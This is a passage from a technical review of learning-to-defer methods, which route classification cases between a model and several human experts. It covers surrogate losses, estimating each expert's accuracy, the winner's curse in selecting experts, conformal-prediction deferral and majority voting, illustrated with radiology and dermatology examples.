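Here ℓ_y is the smooth loss for choosing the correct class, and ℓ_j is the smooth loss for choosing expert j. If ℓ is the negative log share and c_j is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, L is the softmax loss. A hospital can set c_j differently to account for an expert's time. Suppose c_j is 0.15 when a consultant reads a film correctly and 1 when she reads it incorrectly. Her term then has weight 0.85 on the films she gets right, and the trained policy compares the model's confidence with 0.85 · α_j(x). If she is right on 90% of films of some kind, this threshold is 0.765, so a model with a confidence of 0.80 classifies those films itself.

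Consistency guarantees nothing about real training, which stops early and uses a particular network. Mao and colleagues therefore prove bounds for a given family of networks that also apply before training reaches the minimum. If the family contains a network with the lowest possible surrogate loss, the bound for the log version is

excess error ≤ √2 · (J + 1) · √ε

where ε is the remaining distance between the surrogate loss and its minimum, and the excess error is the system's loss above the best in the family. With two experts and ε = 0.0001, the excess is at most 4.2 percentage points. With ten experts it is at most 15.6 points. These are ceilings, and the actual excess may be far smaller.

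For a more limited family, the bound has an additional term. A network with straight-line boundaries might fit any one film well but be unable to fit all of them together. The additional term measures this difference and does not shrink with longer training, so the bound does not guarantee that a limited network will find the best policy available to it.

Mao and colleagues also derive a bound for a finite number of training cases, which they believe is the first for several experts. The bound is tighter with more cases and looser with more experts. But more experts can also lower the best error any policy could reach, so the bound doesn't determine whether a hospital should add one.

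### Training only the policy

The losses above train the model and the policy together. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues) instead starts from an existing classifier. Its main example is a large language model, which could take weeks or months to retrain. A hospital that bought its classifier may be unable to retrain it.

Because the fixed model has already chosen its answer, the policy needs only J + 1 options, which are to keep the case or to send it to one of the experts. The loss is

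L = 1{h(x) = y} · ℓ_0 + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ_j

where ℓ_0 is the smooth loss for keeping the case. The first term counts only if the fixed model was right. In the pneumonia example, if the model had answered "fluid", training would raise the score of expert A and lower that of expert B. The score for keeping the film is the fixed model's own highest class score, which this stage leaves unchanged. Joint training would also raise the pneumonia score, to correct the classifier.

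The guarantee has one term for how well the first stage trained the model and another for how well the second stage trained the policy. A good policy can send the cases a poor model would get wrong to experts, but it doesn't make the model itself more accurate.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with larger neural networks as the experts. The fixed model was right on 70.56% of the images. System accuracy was 72.63% with one expert, 75.84% with two and 77.68% with three. When they added a penalty of 0.30 to 0.34 errors for each deferral, accuracy fell to 71.73%, 72.31% and 72.42%, because a small advantage no longer justified deferring. The experts differed in size, so the gains may reflect the quality of the added networks more than their number.

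### When a perfect policy exists

When a network can represent only a limited set of policies, the softmax and OvA losses can also be lower for a policy that makes mistakes than for one in that set that makes none, so training may not find the error-free policy. The two-stage loss has a guarantee against this only when each expert's cost is constant, which excludes costs based on errors.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, propose new losses for both kinds of training. In the version they tested for joint training, with costs of 0 and 1, the loss is one minus the combined share of the correct class and all the experts who were right. In the pneumonia example, the loss starts at 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and can fall to zero however the share is divided between pneumonia and expert A. A policy that makes no mistakes can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.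 On artificial data that a linear policy could handle perfectly, training with the new losses reached nearly 100% system accuracy, while training with the earlier losses did not find such a policy.

At the minimum of this loss, the whole share goes to whoever is most likely to be right, so the shares identify the best decision-maker but no longer show how accurate she is.

For a fixed model, the new loss weights each option by the number of other options that were wrong, minus n − 2, where n is the number of options, including the model. Suppose the options are the model and experts A and B. If only A is right, A has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so training raises A's score. If only B is wrong, B has a weight of −1 and the others have 0. The logarithmic version of the loss can then fall without limit as B's share approaches zero.

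The guarantee assumes that at most one decision-maker is right on any case, which rules out this situation. Mao and colleagues tested the loss under that condition, with three simulated experts who covered separate sets of classes. System accuracy was 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points higher than with their earlier two-stage loss, which they describe as comparable. In a hospital, several doctors and the model will often be right on the same easy film, so the guarantee does not apply there.

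### Joint or separate training

Joint training lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can draw only a straight boundary. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information the model lacks. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and may separate the classes in neither. With joint training, it can defer the larger group to the expert and use its one boundary for the smaller group.

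A hypothetical example shows how much specialising the model can help. Suppose the larger group makes up 70% of cases. A model trained alone is right on 70% of cases in each group, while a specialised one is right on 95% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger. If the expert takes the larger group and is always right on it, system accuracy is 91% with the first model and 98.5% with the second.

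If the expert is absent and the model has to decide every case, the specialised model is right on 63.5% of cases and the general model on 70%. In this example, joint training is still better overall unless the expert is away more than about 54% of the time. Joint training would be harder to defend if mistakes on the cases left to the expert were also the most dangerous. When the staff changes, separate training also lets the hospital retrain the policy without retraining the classifier.

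The conflict arises because networks and data are limited. At the minimum of the softmax or OvA loss with a fully flexible network, the class scores are in the right order even on cases that go to an expert, so the model could take over those cases without losing accuracy. Designers can also choose how far the model specialises. Mozannar and Sontag multiply the classification term by an adjustable weight on the cases that the expert got right. A weight below 1 makes those cases count less in training, so the model is fitted more to the expert's mistakes. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* specialises the model further, for a single human, by alternating between two steps. It trains the model only on cases where the model's loss is lower than the human's, then refits the policy to predict which of the two has the lower loss.

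### First results with two to ten experts

Verma and colleagues compared the softmax loss, the OvA loss and the mixture model on three tasks: skin lesions from HAM10000, galaxies from the Galaxy Zoo project, and hate speech. They started with two experts and added others, mostly in order of increasing accuracy, until there were ten. For each task they kept the network the same apart from the extra outputs, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

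The skin experts were entirely simulated, because HAM10000 has no individual doctors' answers. The first guessed among the seven classes. The second was right on 25% of malignant lesions and 15% of the others. Later experts included a melanoma specialist who was right on 75% of melanomas, a neural network that also received data such as the patient's age, and two experienced dermatologists who were right 80% of the time. For galaxies and hate speech, most experts used recorded human annotations. Two repeated them unchanged, and others replaced some of them with guesses or flipped them.

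On skin lesions and galaxies, system accuracy with the OvA loss never fell below that of the model alone, but it did with the softmax loss and with the mixture model. On hate speech, the three methods performed about equally well.

The softmax result is more surprising than the mixture model's, because the softmax loss is consistent and the optimal rule is never worse than the model alone. The first two skin experts were so inaccurate that a good policy would have let the model classify almost every image, and more accurate experts could only have raised the best possible accuracy. Any drop below the model's own accuracy therefore comes from training on limited data. Verma and colleagues suggest that the OvA loss may do better because its estimates of expert accuracy are better calibrated.

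That advantage may depend on the experts. The joint-training tests in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* used two simulated experts, each perfect on 30% of the classes and wrong on the rest. Mao and colleagues compared a loss from Verma and colleagues with the logarithmic version of their own 2023 family. The logarithmic version is the softmax loss, so the loss from Verma and colleagues was probably OvA. Results for the two losses were within one percentage point of each other on all four image collections.

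Their new loss was about as accurate but sent far more images to the experts. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the model classified 65% of the images itself under the loss from Verma and colleagues, 79% under the 2023 loss and 27% under the new one. System accuracy was between 95.8% and 96.1% in all three cases. If the experts had been people, the new loss would have given them at least twice as many images to read for a gain of at most 0.3 percentage points in accuracy.

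## How well can the system estimate each expert's accuracy?

A deferral policy only has to rank the options correctly to route a case, but the accuracy of its estimates of α_j(x) also matters. When a film with a possible lung collapse goes to the lung physician, the hospital uses the estimates to explain the choice to its staff: 88% for her and 62% for the model. If she is actually right 70% of the time, the 88% estimate misleads her colleagues, even if she is still the best choice. If she is off duty, the system needs a sound estimate for the next doctor.

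The system calculates the estimate from the score for "defer to expert j", and the formula depends on the loss used in training.

### Recovering accuracy from the softmax loss

As derived earlier, expert j's share at the minimum of the softmax loss is t_j = α_j(x)/(1 + Σ_i α_i(x)). The classes together have the share 1/(1 + Σ_i α_i(x)), which is whatever the experts leave. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator:

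α_j(x) = t_j / (1 − Σ_i t_i)

Suppose expert A is right on 90% of films of some kind and expert B on 80%. The denominator is 2.70, so A's share is 0.333, B's is 0.296, and the classes' is 0.370. The formula then returns 0.333/0.370 = 0.90 for A and 0.296/0.370 = 0.80 for B.

In practice, training stops short of the minimum. If A's share drifts to 0.36 while B's stays at its correct value of 0.296, only 0.344 is left for the classes. The estimated accuracies become about 1.05 for A, which is not a valid probability, and 0.86 for B, which is too high even though B's share is correct. The error in B's estimate is harder to notice because 0.86 is plausible. If A is off duty and the model's confidence is 0.83, the system sends the film to B, although the model is more likely to be right.

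Verma and colleagues point out both defects: the estimate has no upper limit, and an error in one expert's share can spread to the others. Writing out the shares shows how it spreads, because the total Z cancels:

estimate for expert j = exp(d_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The denominator contains only class scores and is the same for every expert. If A's score alone is too high, only A's estimate is wrong. If the class scores are too low, every expert's estimate is too high by the same factor. In the example, the sum of the class scores is about 7% too low, which accounts for all of B's error and part of A's. This shared error cannot change which expert ranks first, but it can make all of them seem more accurate than the model.

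*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) proposes a loss that rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case. The same formula still recovers the best expert's accuracy, but not the others'. If B is right on half of the 10% of films that A gets wrong, training rewards B on only 5% of films. B's estimated accuracy is then 0.05 instead of 0.80, and a hospital looking for someone to replace A would rule B out.

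### A separate output for each expert

With the OvA loss, the estimate for expert j is 1/(1 + exp(−d_j)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A score of 2.20 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.90, and a score of 1.39 to 0.80. If A's score rises to 2.60, A's estimate rises to 0.93 and B's does not change, because the formula uses only each expert's own score. Training on A's answers can still affect B's score, because both scores come from one network with shared weights.

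Verma and colleagues compared the two estimates on CIFAR-10 with synthetic experts. In the first simulation, the team consisted of 4 to 20 copies of one expert, who was right on 70% of the images in five classes and guessed on the other five. The average ECE was about 2% with the OvA loss and about 4.5% with the softmax loss. They capped the softmax estimates at 1 before measuring ECE, so the softmax error without the cap would be at least as large.

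In the second simulation, one of four experts always guessed, while the accuracy of the other three on five classes rose from 20% to 95%. The OvA loss gave a good estimate of the guesser's accuracy throughout. With the softmax loss, the guesser's ECE rose with the others' accuracy, except for a dip at 80%, but never exceeded a few percentage points. Verma and colleagues conclude that the softmax system overrates the guesser. The experiment does not prove this, because ECE measures the size of an error and not its direction, but class scores that are too low would have that effect.

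The OvA loss also had the lowest calibration error on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. The mixture model had by far the highest, which is unsurprising because its weights are not estimates of accuracy.

### The asymmetric softmax

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the softmax function does not cause estimates above 1. The paper proves that the problem affects every symmetric loss used in Mozannar and Sontag's reduction, meaning every loss that treats "defer" exactly like another class. Capping the estimates at 1 helps little, because an expert with an estimate of 1.2 then appears infallible.

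Their solution, the asymmetric softmax, applies an ordinary softmax to the classes alone. Let R be the sum of exp(s_k) over every class except the model's favourite, whose score is s_top. Then

model confidence = exp(s_top) / (exp(s_top) + R)

estimate for expert j = exp(d_j) / (exp(d_j) + R)

Both fractions have the same form and the same R, so neither can exceed 1 and the highest score always has the highest probability. If the exponentials of the class scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, R is 0.30 and model confidence is 0.70. An expert with exp(d_j) = 2.70 has an estimated accuracy of 0.90. If exp(d_j) were ten times larger, the estimate would still be only 0.99. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a yes-or-no loss for whether the expert was right, and Cao and colleagues prove that this combined loss is consistent.

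They tested the method with a single expert whose answers came from human annotations. ImageNet-16H consists of photographs with added noise.

| Images or text | Measure | Softmax | OvA | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ECE | 6.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| | Coverage | 41% | 93% | 94% |
| | System error | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Hate speech | ECE | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| | Coverage | 70% | 77% | 82% |
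| | System error | 8.7% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet-16H | ECE | 22.9% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| | Coverage | 26% | 22% | 39% |
| | System error | 15.1% | 14.2% | 12.6% |

On CIFAR-10H, the two softmax methods had almost the same low error rate, but the ordinary one deferred about ten times as many images to the person. Inflated estimates of the person's accuracy would explain this difference. But they cannot fully explain how often a method defers, because on ImageNet-16H the OvA loss was better calibrated than the ordinary softmax loss and still deferred more.

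The formula extends to several experts, but Montreuil and colleagues found a problem in training. R appears in every expert's estimate, so training can lower those estimates by raising the scores of the wrong classes. For example, suppose a film shows pneumonia, and the model gives probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for normal and 0.10 for fluid. Eight experts, each with an estimate of 0.80, all miss the pneumonia. With a step of size 1, training the classifier alone would lower the scores for normal and fluid by 0.2 and 0.1, but the asymmetric loss raises them by about 4.1 and 2.0.

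In a CIFAR-10 test with synthetic experts of overlapping ability, system accuracy with the asymmetric softmax fell from 86.0% with 8 experts to 78.3% with 32. A classifier working alone was about 91% accurate. The method proposed in the same paper, which combines an ordinary softmax for the classes with a separate logistic output for each expert, stayed at about 92%.

### Calibration and system accuracy

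In Verma and colleagues' first simulation, the OvA loss gave higher system accuracy than the softmax loss in smaller teams, up to 12 experts according to their text and 16 according to a figure caption. With 20 experts, the softmax loss gave higher accuracy, but its calibration was still worse.

The simulation's design helps explain this. The experts were identical copies, so it mattered only whether the system deferred, not which expert it chose. No expert was right on more than 70% of any class, while system accuracy was far higher, so most of the correct answers must have come from the model. When the model's confidence on an image is 0.97, estimating an expert's accuracy at 0.75 instead of 0.70 doesn't change whether the system defers, but it adds as much to the ECE as the same error on an image where the model and expert are closely matched. The softmax loss may simply have trained a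 better classifier at that team size.

Lower calibration error therefore doesn't guarantee higher system accuracy, so a developer who wants both has to measure both. Some researchers evaluate only the system's decisions. For example, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy, to evaluate a method that learns a language model's accuracy from delayed human feedback.

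Predicting more accurately which expert is right may improve results only slightly. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a system chose among answers from several language-model agents. A rule trained to predict which answers were correct picked a correct one 49.9% of the time, no better than the existing rule of choosing the most confident agent's answer. A perfect rule would have reached only 54.9%, because no agent answered correctly in the remaining rounds.

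Calibrated estimates can also be useless for routing, as when the system uses the lung physician's average accuracy as its estimate for every film. Readers A and B specialise in fractures and lung nodules respectively, and their average accuracies are 78.5% and 79%. If the system uses these averages, the ECE is zero, but every film goes to B and system accuracy is 79%. If it uses estimates for each type of film that are all 5 points too high, the ECE is 5%, but every film goes to the right specialist and system accuracy is 91%.

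The Brier score is better for the estimates that route films correctly. It is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the reader was right and 0 if not, so lower is better. For reader A, it is 0.169 with the average and 0.153 with the inflated estimates for each type.

### The cost of picking the highest estimate

If ten doctors are each right on 80% of films and the hospital grades each on 100 films, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the highest score averages about 86%. The highest score would average about 83% with three doctors, or about 82% with ten doctors graded on 1,000 films each.

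Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each score is accurate on average, but the doctor with the highest score has usually been lucky. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments after a randomized experiment, notes that a decision-maker who only wants the best option needs to identify it, not estimate its value accurately. When the ten doctors are equally good, picking any of them is fine.

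But a deferral policy also compares the inflated score with the model's confidence. If the model is right on 83% of these films, the policy should leave them all to the model. About 88% of the time, however, at least one of the ten doctors will score above 83%, and the policy will then defer the films and lose 3 points of accuracy on them. Each additional doctor makes this mistake more likely, although an extra expert never makes the optimal rule worse.

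If the doctors really differ in accuracy, part of the top scorer's lead is real and the rest is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for separating the two, developed for language models that try out changes to themselves. Suppose the doctors' true accuracies have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of ten averages 87.7%, a lead of 7.7 points over the mean. True differences account for 9/25 of the variance in the scores, so on average only 36% of that lead is real, and the top scorer's true accuracy is about 82.8%.

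Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimate with Bayesian methods, which here means moving each score towards the team average. The hospital would keep 36% of each doctor's gap from the average and report 82.8% for the top scorer. If the doctors were all equally good, it would keep none of the gap. Or it could grade the top scorer on new films, since luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

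Calibrating each expert's estimates does not remove the problem. Suppose half the films are easy and both doctors are right on 90% of them, while the other half are hard and both are right on 70%. The system gives the first doctor an estimate of 0.80 on every film. It gives the second 0.90 on easy films and 0.70 on hard ones. Both sets of estimates are perfectly calibrated. But the policy picks the first doctor only on hard films, where her estimate is 0.80 but she is right 70% of the time. If the model's confidence on hard films is 0.75, the policy defers them all and loses 5 points of accuracy on them.

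The same thing happens when software chooses among answers. In *StartLux-Decision*, a preprint from the company StartLux, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) examined answers to which their model had assigned 80–90% confidence. Without selection, 92% of these answers were correct, but only 78% were correct when the system picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidates. Recalibrating to account for how the system selected the answer reduced the gaps between confidence and accuracy to at most 2.7 points across 184 settings. A deferral system could likewise check its estimate of each doctor's accuracy on only the films that the policy would send to her.

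The overstatement also affects claims about the whole system. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. Using the standard method to evaluate the assignments from predicted outcomes, they estimated employment gains of around 60%. They show that such false gains can arise even if the predictions are accurate, stable and calibrated, and the policy is trained and evaluated on separate data.

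A hospital would make this mistake if it calculated system accuracy by averaging the estimates for whichever doctors the policy chose. If every doctor has read every test film, the hospital can instead count the chosen doctors' actual errors. If only one doctor read each film and the hospital assigned readers at random, it can count errors on the films where the policy would have chosen the doctor who read them. With ten doctors equally likely to get a film, about one deferred film in ten is usable.

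A single estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. For a doctor who is right on 86 of 100 films, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 91%. If a doctor chosen in advance has a true accuracy of 80%, the whole interval lies above that figure about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 23% for the top scorer among ten doctors who all have that accuracy. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides an interval that remains valid for the top scorer. It allows for dependence between candidates, which matters because doctors who grade the same films tend to get the same difficult ones wrong.

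## Can a threshold and a record of each expert's errors replace training?

Most trained policies need every expert's answers on thousands of past cases. When a doctor joins or leaves, the hospital usually has to collect new answers and train again. Bary and colleagues' method avoids this training. It uses an existing classifier, some images with known labels, and a table of each expert's past answers. The method defers a case when the classifier's output crosses a threshold, and it uses the table to choose the expert.

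### Building the prediction set

For each new image, the method first uses conformal prediction to build a *prediction set*, a list of plausible labels that contains the right label with a probability chosen in advance.

Suppose a hospital sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types and accepts sets of possible labels that miss the correct label 10% of the time. It takes 99 labelled images that were not in the model's training data. Each image gets a score, which is 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label. The hospital finds the 90th smallest score, because 90 is 90% of 100, the number of images plus one. If that score is 0.82, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.18.

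The new image has a score too, although nobody can calculate it without the correct label. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. The 90% chance holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

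The score, known as LAC, comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). Bary and colleagues also tried two alternatives, APS and RAPS, which add labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. RAPS also penalises large sets.

If the prediction set has one label, the model decides. With LAC and a cut-off above 0.5, at most one label can reach the cut-off and enter the set, so the rule is the same as Chow's threshold on model confidence. With a lower cut-off, the model decides on an image if the most likely label reaches the cut-off and the second most likely does not.

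### Choosing between two dermatologists

If the set C has several labels, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. Bary and colleagues call this record *segregativity*:

segregativity of expert j on C = (past cases with y in C and m_j = y) / (past cases with both y and m_j in C)

This is the expert's accuracy in the part of her table where both the correct label and her answer are in the set. If the set is empty, the case goes to the expert with the highest overall accuracy.

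Suppose two dermatologists have each classified the same number of images, 140, with 20 of each lesion type. Dr A classified 114 correctly and Dr B 96. Of the 20 melanomas, Dr A identified 14 and mistook five for moles. Of the 20 moles, she identified 15 and mistook four for melanomas. Dr B identified 18 melanomas and 18 moles, and confused one type with the other three times. The table shows which doctor would get a new image.

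| Prediction set | Dr A's record | Dr B's record | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | not needed | not needed | Model |
| Melanoma, mole | 29 of 38 (76%) | 36 of 39 (92%) | Dr B |
| Benign keratosis, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis | 51 of 57 (89%) | 36 of 54 (67%) | Dr A |
| All seven types, or none | 114 of 140 (81%) | 96 of 140 (69%) | Dr A |

Dr A is better overall, but an image that could show either a melanoma or a mole goes to Dr B. When the model cannot rule anything out, the image goes to the generalist.

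The table does not help the method when there are only two classes. The only set with more than one label then contains both, so segregativity equals overall accuracy and every deferred case goes to the same expert. Many medical tasks have only two classes, such as deciding whether a tissue sample contains a tumour.

### Results with recorded human answers

Bary and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 of 10,000 small photographs. They split the photographs 20 different ways, each time using 1,000 for calibration and 9,000 for testing. For each photograph, the system could choose among the roughly 50 people who had labelled it. These results are for RAPS.

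| Network | Model alone | Most accurate person for every image | Deferral by overall accuracy | Deferral by segregativity | Images deferred by segregativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 77% |
| VGG-11 | 92.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 63% |
| DenseNet-161 | 94.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96% |

The method was more accurate than both the model and the most accurate available person, but people still labelled most of the photographs. Bary and colleagues report up to 11 times less work for experts, measured as photographs per person consulted. That number fell from about 49 to 4 because the method spread the work over more people. The total number of photographs sent to people fell by at most 37% in these tests.

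The miss rate controls how much the system defers, and Bary and colleagues report results at whichever rate gave the highest accuracy. This slightly overstates the accuracy of every method they tuned this way. Building the sets differently could also reduce deferrals. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims to produce more single-label sets, and often cuts the number of other sets substantially, for example by 20%, while making the sets only slightly larger on average.

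In the second dataset, ImageNet-16H, people had labelled noisy versions of photographs that the models received without noise. The models were right on 97.5% to 99.1% of the photographs, and the most accurate available person was right on 96.2%. The method's largest gain over the model was about one percentage point, or two photographs in a test set of 200. It deferred only about 11 of the 200.

In the main test on CIFAR-10H, the method had all of each person's other answers, about 20 per class. With VGG-11 and APS, its accuracy fell below that of the most accurate available person when it had about 15 answers per class. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Bary and colleagues identified the most accurate person with hindsight. But small records make it hard to tell people apart. With five answers per class, a two-label set leaves at most ten relevant answers per person. If 50 people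 are each right 95% of the time, about 30 will have a perfect record on ten answers. The method then has to break the tie at random or by cost.

The method helped more when the annotators were less accurate. When Bary and colleagues kept only the least accurate quarter of the annotators, the method beat the best of those remaining by 3.03 percentage points.

### Comparison with trained policies

Bary and colleagues did not compare the method with a trained policy. The other deferral rules they tested also used prediction sets, but chose the expert at random or by overall accuracy. The results show that the table helps to choose an expert, but they do not show whether a trained policy would choose better.

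They object to training because it requires so much labelled data and computation. In the earlier work they cite, trained policies used between 700 and 179,200 labelled samples, often several thousand, and many systems needed experts to label the whole training set. Training took between 4 and 1,000 passes through the data, usually more than 200.

The table on CIFAR-10H used about 200 answers per person. The 1,000 calibration photographs needed only correct labels and were used for every person, so adding someone would require that person's answers but no retraining. But these figures come from different tasks and don't show how much data a trained policy would need to match the table. A fair test would run the table and a trained policy on the same cases and include the loss from *When More Experts Hurt*, which outperformed earlier losses in that paper's experiments.

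The choice of experts would matter too, because simulated experts can favour a method based on classes. Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their table treats an expert as equally good on every image of a class. A dermatologist may recognise melanomas easily on pale skin and often miss them on dark skin, but her table has only one row for melanoma. A trained policy can learn such a difference from the image, unless the experts are simulated with accuracy set by class alone, which removes the difference. Verma and colleagues simulated nine of their ten skin experts that way.

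### Deferring to experts who are worse than the model

The method never compares the model with the experts, so, like a single threshold on uncertainty, it defers an image with two plausible labels even if every dermatologist is less likely than the model to be right. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller warn in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) that deferring the cases with the largest sets does not guarantee that the expert will classify them accurately.

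Adjusting the miss rate helps if the experts are worse than the model on nearly everything. On ImageNet-16H, the model classified almost every photograph itself at the best rates. But the same rate applies to all images, so adjusting it cannot make the policy defer the pairs of lesion types that the dermatologists distinguish well and leave the pairs that confuse them to the model.

### The guarantee and single-label sets

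The method treats a single-label set as evidence that the model is reliable, but the guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example with two classes and a 10% miss rate. In the first case, 80% of images have the correct single label, 10% have both labels, and 10% have the wrong single label. In the second, 90% have both labels and 10% have the wrong single label. Both cases satisfy the guarantee, but the model is wrong on 11% of the images it would keep in the first case and on all of them in the second.

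Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, analyse this error rate for two classes. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the remaining misses must come from single-label sets:

error on single-label sets = (miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

With seven classes, larger sets can also miss the right label, so the formula gives an upper limit. If 40% of the sets have one label, none are empty and the miss rate is 10%, the model could be wrong on up to 25% of the images it keeps. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add that the exact figure needs a correction when the system is calibrated once on a limited number of images, and that earlier papers got this wrong.

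In practice, single-label sets usually do better than this limit. On HAM10000, Mehrtens and colleagues found that they contained the right label more often than the guarantee required. They attribute this to the network's own confidence, which conformal prediction does not control. They consider accepting only single-label predictions to raise accuracy an incorrect use of the technique, and recommend choosing a confidence threshold with a guarantee on the accuracy of the accepted predictions. A hospital could use such a threshold to decide when to defer and still choose the dermatologist from the table.

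The misses were also uneven across lesion types. Sets for moles contained the right label more often than the target rate, while those for every other lesion type, including melanoma, did so less often. If a melanoma gets a set containing only "mole", the model does not defer, so no dermatologist sees the image. Calibrating each lesion type separately would address this, but it requires enough labelled images of the rare types. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual case from limited data without assumptions about the distribution. They also found that the miss rate varies with the classifier's confidence.

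The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can produce prediction sets that miss the right label too often. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for this reason. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, about 6% of calibration sets would produce prediction sets that contain the right label less than 85% of the time. More calibration images make this much less likely.

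The system also has to be calibrated for the hospital that uses it. When Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tumour classifier on images from some clinics and applied it to others, the guarantee failed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. A change in how common each disease is can also break the guarantee.

### Mistakes missing from the record

Segregativity ignores any past answer outside the current set. Suppose an expert saw 100 images whose correct labels were all in the set. She was right on 57, chose a wrong label inside the set on 3, and a label outside it on 40. Her segregativity is 57/60, or 95%, but her accuracy is only 57%. A colleague with 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones inside the set scores 85%, so the case goes to the less accurate expert.

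The score would make more sense if experts had to choose from the set, because the first expert could not then give those 40 answers. Some decision-support systems impose this rule, but they are designed to help a person decide, not to select which person to ask. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends such systems to several experts. In Bary and colleagues' method, the chosen expert can give any label, so the record should count all her answers to images whose correct label is in the set.

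The same table could give an estimate of α_j(x) to compare with the model's confidence. The hospital would weight the expert's accuracy on each lesion type by the model's probability for that type and add the results. Suppose the model gives melanoma 0.46, mole 0.41 and the other five types 0.13 in total. Dr A is right on 70% of melanomas, 75% of moles and 85% of the rest, so her estimated accuracy on this image is 0.74. Dr B's figures are 90%, 90% and 60%, which give 0.86. The image would go to Dr B, whose estimate is higher than both Dr A's and the model's confidence of 0.46. If both experts' estimates were lower than the model's confidence, the model would keep the image. Unlike the prediction set, this calculation needs the model's probabilities to be well calibrated.

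Despite its flaws, segregativity improved the choice of person on CIFAR-10H. With VGG-11 and LAC, the same miss rate happened to be best both for segregativity and for choosing the person with the highest overall accuracy. Both rules therefore deferred the same photographs, about 6,000 of the 9,000, and differed only in who received them. System accuracy was 99.38% with segregativity and 99.03% with overall accuracy, so segregativity led to about a third fewer errors. A threshold can therefore be enough for choosing when to defer if another method, even a simple table of past answers, is used to choose the person.

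## When should more than one expert see a case?

Most of the policies so far send a deferred case to one person. A hospital could instead have several doctors read a difficult film and combine their answers, which takes more time but may catch mistakes.

Suppose a chest X-ray either shows a collapsed lung or doesn't, and three doctors read it independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. A majority vote is right when all three doctors are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), which together happens 89.6% of the time. If the doctors' accuracies are instead 95%, 60% and 60%, the vote is right only 81.6% of the time, and the hospital would do better to ask the best doctor alone.

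The two weaker doctors change the result only when they both disagree with the best doctor. They correct her mistake on 0.05 × 0.6² = 1.8% of films, but overrule her when she is right on 0.95 × 0.4² = 15.2%. If the best doctor's accuracy is a and each colleague's is b, the majority vote is more accurate than she is only when b/(1 − b) is greater than √(a/(1 − a)). Her colleagues must therefore be right more than 81% of the time if her accuracy is 95%, and about 67% of the time if it is 80%.

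A weighted vote prevents the loss. If there are two possible answers and the doctors' errors are independent, the best weight for a doctor with accuracy α is ln(α/(1 − α)), which is 2.94 at 95% and 0.41 at 60%. The weaker doctors can then never outvote the best one, so accuracy stays at 95%, but the hospital also has no reason to ask for their readings.

### Shared errors

Doctors with similar training who look at the same film often make the same mistake. Suppose three doctors all get certain misleading films wrong and make independent errors on the rest. If each doctor is right on 80% of all films, the accuracy of their majority vote is as follows.

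| Share of films that mislead all three | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

In the last row, the doctors make no other mistakes, so they always agree and a vote is no more accurate than one doctor. Voting can even lower accuracy on films that most doctors get wrong. If each of three independent doctors has a 40% chance of being right, their majority vote has a 35% chance.

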